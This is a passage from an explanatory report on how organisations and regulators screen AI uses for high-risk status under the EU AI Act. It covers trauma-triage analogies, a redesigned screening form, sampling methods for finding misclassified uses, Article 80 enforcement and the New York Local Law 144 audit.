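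The same method can measure the effect of each question. The Swiss figures in this table come from *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, which recalculated one trauma centre's results with a criterion changed or removed.

| Trigger | Severe injuries it adds | False alarms it adds | False alarms per severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: consciousness score below 14 instead of below 9 | 9 | 28 | 3 |
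| Norway: patient factors | 33 | 223 | 7 |
| Norway: fall from a height | 7 | 69 | 10 |
| Switzerland: all occupants in car and truck accidents | 8 | 257 | 32 |
| Norway: vehicle crash criteria | 1 | 145 | 145 |

The triggers at the top of the table are worth keeping, and those at the bottom are worth reconsidering. Few people would have guessed that being 61 would rank above a car crash. An organisation could build the same kind of table for AI uses by logging which question sent each use to review and what the reviewer decided. This could take years, because ten of the Norwegian criteria had come up fewer than ten times in five years, too seldom to judge.

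#### Ontario's change from two signs to one

Ontario came closest to testing a total against single triggers in practice. Before 2015, a patient who was not deeply unconscious needed two abnormal signs out of four to qualify on vital signs, so dangerously low blood pressure alone was not enough. Under the new criteria, low blood pressure alone was enough, at a less extreme threshold.

Tillmann and colleagues followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario from 2009 to 2020. Over the whole period, 63.5% of severely injured patients did not go to a trauma centre first. When the new criteria came in, the rate at which severely injured patients went to the wrong kind of hospital fell by 15.2%. It then rose by 2.4% a year, which cancelled about two-thirds of the gain over nearly five years. Ontario had also changed its lists of injuries and accidents and added special rules for older patients, so single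 triggers can account for only part of the improvement.

A better list helps only if people apply it. The Swiss centre missed 20% of severely injured patients, but correct use of the same criteria would have cut that to 4.6%. No rewording in the table above makes nearly as large a difference. At the Norwegian hospital, 450 people got a trauma team without meeting any criterion, often because ambulance staff were worried about them. Eleven of them were severely injured, the same 11 whom every version of the form would have missed. An AI screen could likewise include a box that lets anyone ask for a review without giving a reason that fits the list.

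### A description in the applicant's own words

Closed questions are quick and a program can process them, but the answers don't show whether the applicant misunderstood them. Iowa State's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) uses only closed questions. The researcher must then describe the study in writing, and staff compare the description with the answers. If the two conflict, the university withdraws the exemption. The university plans to reduce or drop this check once it is confident that the wizard works.

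Temple's instructions have applicants enter the title and purpose before the other questions. That order has an advantage for AI screens because applicants who have not yet seen which answers lead to a review are less likely to write a description that avoids them. At Iowa State, people write the description after choosing their answers and may make it match, although they can prepare the text in advance from a template. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders, and the advantage would shrink once colleagues shared the questions.

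In either order, the text helps only if someone checks it against the answers. None of the 12 AI Act checkers that Tao and colleagues examined tested whether answers were consistent. A language model could compare the text with the answers on every form for very little money, and its errors would be less serious than errors in classification because it would only flag contradictions for a person.

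### One CV-ranking tool, two screens

Take a company that screens its AI products with three questions:

1. Is this a high-risk AI system?
2. Does the system make decisions about people without human involvement?
3. Could the system cause significant harm?

Two "yes" answers lead to a legal review, and a blank counts as "no".

A hiring tool reads 400 job applications and shows recruiters the best 20. Its manager has heard that preparatory tools are exempt and answers "no" to the first screening question. The second answer is also "no", because recruiters make the final choice. The third question is confusing because the tool saves time and might reduce bias, so the manager leaves it blank. The tool scores zero out of three, but it is clearly high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates and profiles job applicants.

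The manager has not lied. The first question asks the manager for the conclusion that the form is supposed to reach. The second asks for a fact that doesn't affect the tier, and the third invites people to weigh benefits against harms. A single correct "yes" would also have been missed because the threshold is two.

A rewritten version could start with an empty box: "In two or three sentences, say what the system produces, who sees it and what they do next." The form saves the text before it shows the questions:

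1. Will anyone use the output, or might they, for any of the following? *Hiring or managing staff; admissions, teaching or exams; credit, insurance, benefits or emergency services; policing, borders, courts or elections; running roads, water, heating or power; recognising people or their emotions from face, voice or body.*
2. Does the system score, rank, filter or recommend individual people, or might it? *Yes: it puts applicants in order of fit. No: it counts how many applications arrived.*
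3. Is the system part of a physical product or a medical device?
4. If the system failed, could anyone get hurt? *Ignore any human check or backup.*
5. Do your website, sales slides or instructions show any use listed in question 1?

Any "yes", "not sure" or blank sends the form to a reviewer, who has 15 minutes and the sales page open. (A full form would need further questions about the banned practices and the transparency duties.)

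The manager now writes that the tool "reads applications and shows recruiters the strongest candidates", and answers "yes" to questions 1, 2 and 5. A more cautious manager might write that it "helps recruiters organise applications" and answer "no" to question 2. Question 1 would still flag the tool, because the manager would have to lie outright to deny that recruiters use it for hiring. A form that required "yes" to both questions 1 and 2 would apply the both-must-agree rule to questions instead of readers, and would not have flagged the cautious manager's tool.

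This design also causes a good many false alarms. A chatbot that explains the holiday policy would go to review because it might count as managing staff. A tool that finds every CV with a nursing licence and lists them alphabetically would go to review too. That review isn't wasted, though, because a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter has to write down its reasons anyway.

The reviewer can also undo much of the gain. If the new questions catch 96% of high-risk uses and the reviewer keeps 90% of those in the high tier, about 86% of high-risk uses end up there, not much better than the single reader's 80%. A reviewer who thinks a recruiter's final click makes the ranking tool harmless would clear it, as its manager did.

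Some versions of the product would still pass. If a vendor sells general document-ranking software and never mentions recruitment in its sales material, it could truthfully answer "no" to every question, and a customer could then use the software to rank CVs.

One hand-picked case is weak evidence that the rewritten screen works, especially if the wording was written with that case in mind. A fair test would randomly assign half of a company's staff to the old form and half to the new one, and have them screen real products that a panel of lawyers had already classified. Reliably distinguishing 80% sensitivity from 90% would take about 200 judgments of high-risk products on each form, and more if many people judged the same few products. The exempt-wizard pilot had only 542 studies and never compared two wordings on the same ones.

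## How can an organisation or regulator find the uses a screen missed?

A screen will pass some high-risk uses however good its questions are. Those misses are all among the files it rated "low", so someone has to recheck some of those files to find them.

Rechecking every file would defeat the purpose of a quick screen. Rechecking a random sample takes less work and lets the organisation or regulator estimate how many misses remain in the other files.

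### What 100 rechecked passes can tell

In the earlier example, the screen flagged 205 of 1,000 uses, 120 of them correctly, and passed the other 795. Suppose experts recheck 100 of the passed uses, chosen at random, and find that 4 are high-risk. If 4% of all the passed uses are high-risk, the screen missed about 32. It then caught 120 of about 152 high-risk uses, a sensitivity of about 79%.

The true figures in the example are 30 misses and 80% sensitivity, but the organisation can't know that its estimate is close to them. Finding 4 misses in 100 files is compatible with a true miss share of 1.1% to 9.9% (the 95% interval), which means 9 to 79 misses and a sensitivity of 93% to 60%. The organisation therefore can't tell from this sample whether the screen is good or misses two in five high-risk uses.

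Checking more samples narrows the range, but slowly. If the organisation rechecks 100 passes a year for four years and finds 16 misses in total, the range is about 18 to 51 misses, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 87% and 70%. This estimate holds only if the form and the mix of uses stay the same over those years.

The organisation can correct the 4 misses it found, but about 28 remain. To find those, it has to search the other uses that passed the screen for ones that resemble the 4. The estimate should exclude any misses found this way, because the organisation looked where it expected to find them.

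### When the sample contains no misses

If a share *p* of the uses that passed the screen are misses, the chance that a random sample of *n* of them contains no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A sample of 100 with no misses therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a miss share above about 3%.

| Files checked, no misses found | Miss share could still be | Misses among 795 passes | Sensitivity could be as low as |
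|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 80 | 60% |
| 100 | 3% | 24 | 83% |
| 300 | 1% | 8 | 94% |

A compliance officer who reports that a spot check of 30 low-risk files found no errors has not ruled out a screen that misses two high-risk uses in five. (The last row is slightly too pessimistic, because 300 files are a large part of 795.)

A large sample with no misses is also hard to get. If only 2 of the 795 passes were misses, a sample of 300 would still include at least one of them about 60% of the time.

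### Checking doubtful passes more heavily

An organisation can label the passes that are more likely to be wrong as "borderline" before it draws the sample. These might include forms with a blank or "not sure" answer, tools that score or rank people, uses that rely on the Article 6(3) filter, and products that have changed since the screening.

Suppose 200 of the 795 passes are borderline and contain 24 of the 30 misses. If the experts check 50 files from each group, they will find 6.5 misses on average, compared with 3.8 in a simple random sample of 100. Say they find 7:

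| Group | Passes | Checked | Misses found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 200 | 50 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Clear | 595 | 50 | 1 | 11.9 | 12 |
| All | 795 | 100 | 7 | | 36 |

Each miss has to be weighted by the number of passes the checked file represents. Without the weights, 7 misses in 100 checked files would suggest 56 misses overall and a sensitivity of 68%, rather than the weighted 77%. The weighted estimate of misses is fragile because a third of it comes from a single file. Without that file in the sample, the estimate would have been 24. On average, though, the margin of error is about a fifth narrower than for a random sample of the same size.

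Using all 100 checks on the borderline group would find about 12 misses, but the organisation would learn nothing about the other 595 passes. The confident mistakes are among those passes, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer doesn't tick "not sure".

### Reviewing the sample blind

Sampling screened uses will miss any tool that nobody submitted for screening. In a follow-up audit, the state Comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). An organisation can check its list of AI tools against purchase records and software licences, and screen whatever is missing.

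For each sampled use, someone other than the applicant should collect the facts from sources such as the sales page, the settings and a short account by a person who works with the output. The experts shouldn't see the original form or its result. They would still know the result if they knew that every file had passed the screen, so the organiser should mix in perhaps 25 flagged uses. These don't count towards the estimate, but they show whether the experts recognise high-risk uses.

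Two experts should then rate each file separately, because misses are rare enough for reviewers' errors to distort the count. Suppose a single expert wrongly calls 2% of harmless uses high-risk. In a sample with 4 real misses, this adds about 2 false ones and raises the estimate from 32 misses to 48. Two experts will rarely make the same mistake on the same file unless they both misread the rule in the same way.

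The organisation needs to decide in advance what happens when the experts disagree. Suppose both experts rate 3 of the 100 files as high-risk and split on 6 others. Counting only the unanimous files gives an estimate of 24 misses, while counting every file with at least one "high" gives 72. If a third expert reads the 6 files without knowing who voted for what and rates 1 of them high-risk, the estimate would be 32. The choice of rule affects the estimate almost as much as chance in which files are sampled, so a published result should include the range.

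A disputed use can go to a full review before the third expert decides how to count it. For six files, this adds little work.

### Using each miss to improve the form

For every miss, the reviewers should record which answer let the use through and why. A log of reasons makes it possible to tell apart failures that need different repairs:

| Why the use passed | What to change |
|---|---|
| The applicant misread a term | The wording of the question |
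| The applicant left out a fact | The evidence that applicants must attach |
| The product changed after screening | The trigger for a new screening |
| The use is harmful, but its tier is correct | The rule itself |

The case in the last row is not a miss, and changing the form will not help. But a company can report such cases to the European Commission, which plans to collect practical examples from providers and deployers continuously and can add or modify conditions in the Article 6(3) filter.

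Changes to a product's purpose or features, like the update to the supermarket's roster tool, are easy to overlook because the people who update a product are rarely the ones who filled in its form. The release checklist could ask whether the new version uses new data about individuals, produces a score or ranking, reaches a new kind of customer or replaces a human check. If any answer is yes, the product would be screened again. An annual rescreen of all 795 uses that passed would take about 200 hours, at 15 minutes each. Customers can also change a product's purpose, which can make them its legal provider under Article 25, so they need the same checklist for their settings.

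Rewriting a question after a single miss risks fixing a rare problem and adding many false alarms. The case for a change is stronger if three logged misses involve the same term. The organisation can test the new wording on the facts it has already collected and count how many more misses it catches and how many more false alarms it raises. It then needs a fresh sample to find out whether the new form works, because it based the wording on the old misses.

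In its draft guidelines, the Commission also invites providers who are unsure about a single product to ask its AI Act service desk or the national authorities.

### What the checks cost

No published figures seem to exist for the cost of rechecking AI uses. Suppose it is €250 a file, to pay two experts and the person who collects the facts. The sample of 100 then costs €25,000. Checking everything would cost:

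| Group | Passes | Cost | Misses found | Cost per miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 200 | €50,000 | 24 | about €2,100 |
| Clear | 595 | about €149,000 | 6 | about €25,000 |

If the experts recognise every miss, reviewing the whole borderline group would raise sensitivity from 80% to 96%. Reviewing the whole clear group is worthwhile only if a missed use does more than €25,000 of damage on average. Otherwise a sample is enough, perhaps with extra checks on the tools that affect the most people.

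These figures depend on the invented split between the groups, and a real organisation would have to test its own split. Finding 6 misses in one group of 50 and 1 in the other is only moderate evidence that the groups differ, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. A company with 40 AI uses doesn't need these calculations and can recheck every use that passed the screen.

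The harm from a missed high-risk use is harder to estimate. The company may face a fine, a lawsuit or a rushed redesign, but much of the harm falls on job applicants or borrowers and never appears in its accounts. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore check too few files. It may also wrongly count the safeguards for a newly discovered high-risk use as a cost of sampling, even though the law already required them.

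### Article 80 of the AI Act

Regulators can look for misses too. The European Commission's *Article 80* page sets out the procedure for systems whose provider relied on the Article 6(3) filter:

1. A market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system is high-risk evaluates it against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and may set a deadline.
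3. If people also use the system in other countries, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states.
4. The provider must correct every such system it has made available in the EU. If it does not, it faces fines, and the authority can take provisional measures against the system.

Authorities may also carry out "appropriate checks" using the EU database, where providers register exempted systems. These could include random spot checks, but Article 80 sets no minimum number.

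Article 80 does not apply when a provider wrongly concludes that its system isn't on the Annex III list at all, because the provider has not used the filter. The database has no entry for such a system either. Authorities would have to rely on their general powers over non-compliant products, and they would need another list to find these systems. They could copy Freyer and colleagues' method by comparing the sales pages of the most popular recruitment tools with Annex III.

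The penalties also treat honest and deliberate errors differently. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements faces a fine even if it corrects the system. For an honest mistake, Article 80 provides a fine only if the provider misses the deadline. This is fair to companies that misread a difficult rule, but it weakens the incentive to read the rule carefully, since a company that answers "low" in good faith can sell its product until somebody objects. The authority also has to prove intent to fine a provider that corrects its system on time. The Act caps fines for breaches of provider duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two, and in July 2026 the European Union extended this lower cap to companies that have just outgrown the small-business category.

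The July amendment also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the Act must send the office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The office can inspect premises, copy records and order companies to explain their systems. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the companies. Article 80 contains no such duty for national authorities, so other providers may learn less from their rulings about which systems count as high-risk.

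No authority seems to have published a decision or spot check under Article 80, and none could be expected before the Annex III duties start in December 2027. The first checks will mainly concern new products because of the exemption for systems already on sale.

### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late:

- In March 2026 the Commission's list had single points of contact for 8 of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).
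- By 17 June, 9 states had designated both types of authority that the Act requires, 12 had done so partly or had only proposals, and 6 had designated none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law. Of the four most populous states, only Italy was in the first group.
- In September, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries.

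The last two counts are hard to reconcile. Cabas Arráiz lists Austria and Belgium as countries with a central AI authority, while the Future of Life Institute found in June that neither had appointed one. Governments may have appointed authorities over the summer, or the September count may include bodies they have chosen only informally.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late designations as one reason, so the authorities have more time. The European Commission can also open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to appoint a market surveillance authority, but appointing one doesn't provide staff who can read a technical file. Ireland has given the job to 15 existing bodies, and two of them could well read "preparatory task" differently. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation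 unit had 36 staff, and their job is to test AI models, not to check risk tiers.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several organisations asked EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare about themselves. The letter is about the most powerful models, but self-classification also relies on what companies declare.

### Complaints, incident reports and other outside signals

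Authorities with few staff will probably start from complaints. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of the Act, and the Commission has opened an online tool for complaints about systems under the AI Office and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article from a Chinese business news outlet. Whistleblowers may be better at exposing missed uses, because an engineer at the vendor knows what the software does and may know what the company wrote on its form.

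Every member state has named bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, and these can also obtain documents created under the Act. But since the July amendment, they have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which some countries had not appointed by June. They keep any separate powers they have to ask companies directly.

Official incident reports will help less, because a provider that wrongly chose a low tier will probably not file any. An organisation can make up for this by screening a "low" use again whenever a customer or employee complains about it.

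### The spot check in New York

The closest published example of someone rechecking a regulator's work is the state Comptroller's audit of New York City's hiring law. The auditors found 17 potential violations where city officials had found one. The officials had missed all 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If the auditors were right about all 17, the officials caught 1 case in 18, or about 6%.

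That figure measures how well officials spotted missing or inadequate paperwork, not how often companies chose the wrong tier. It also covers only the 32 companies that both groups reviewed, so it can't be generalised to the city's other employers. Still, the exercise shows how much a second reading of the same files can change a result, and a regulator that checks AI Act exemptions could have someone else review a sample of its own checks in the same way.

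State auditors called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors also criticised the lack of proactive enforcement, and that the city department agreed to adopt most of their recommendations.

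The city must create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of its agencies' AI tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City & State reported that by August the city had budgeted six positions for it but had announced nothing about its plans.
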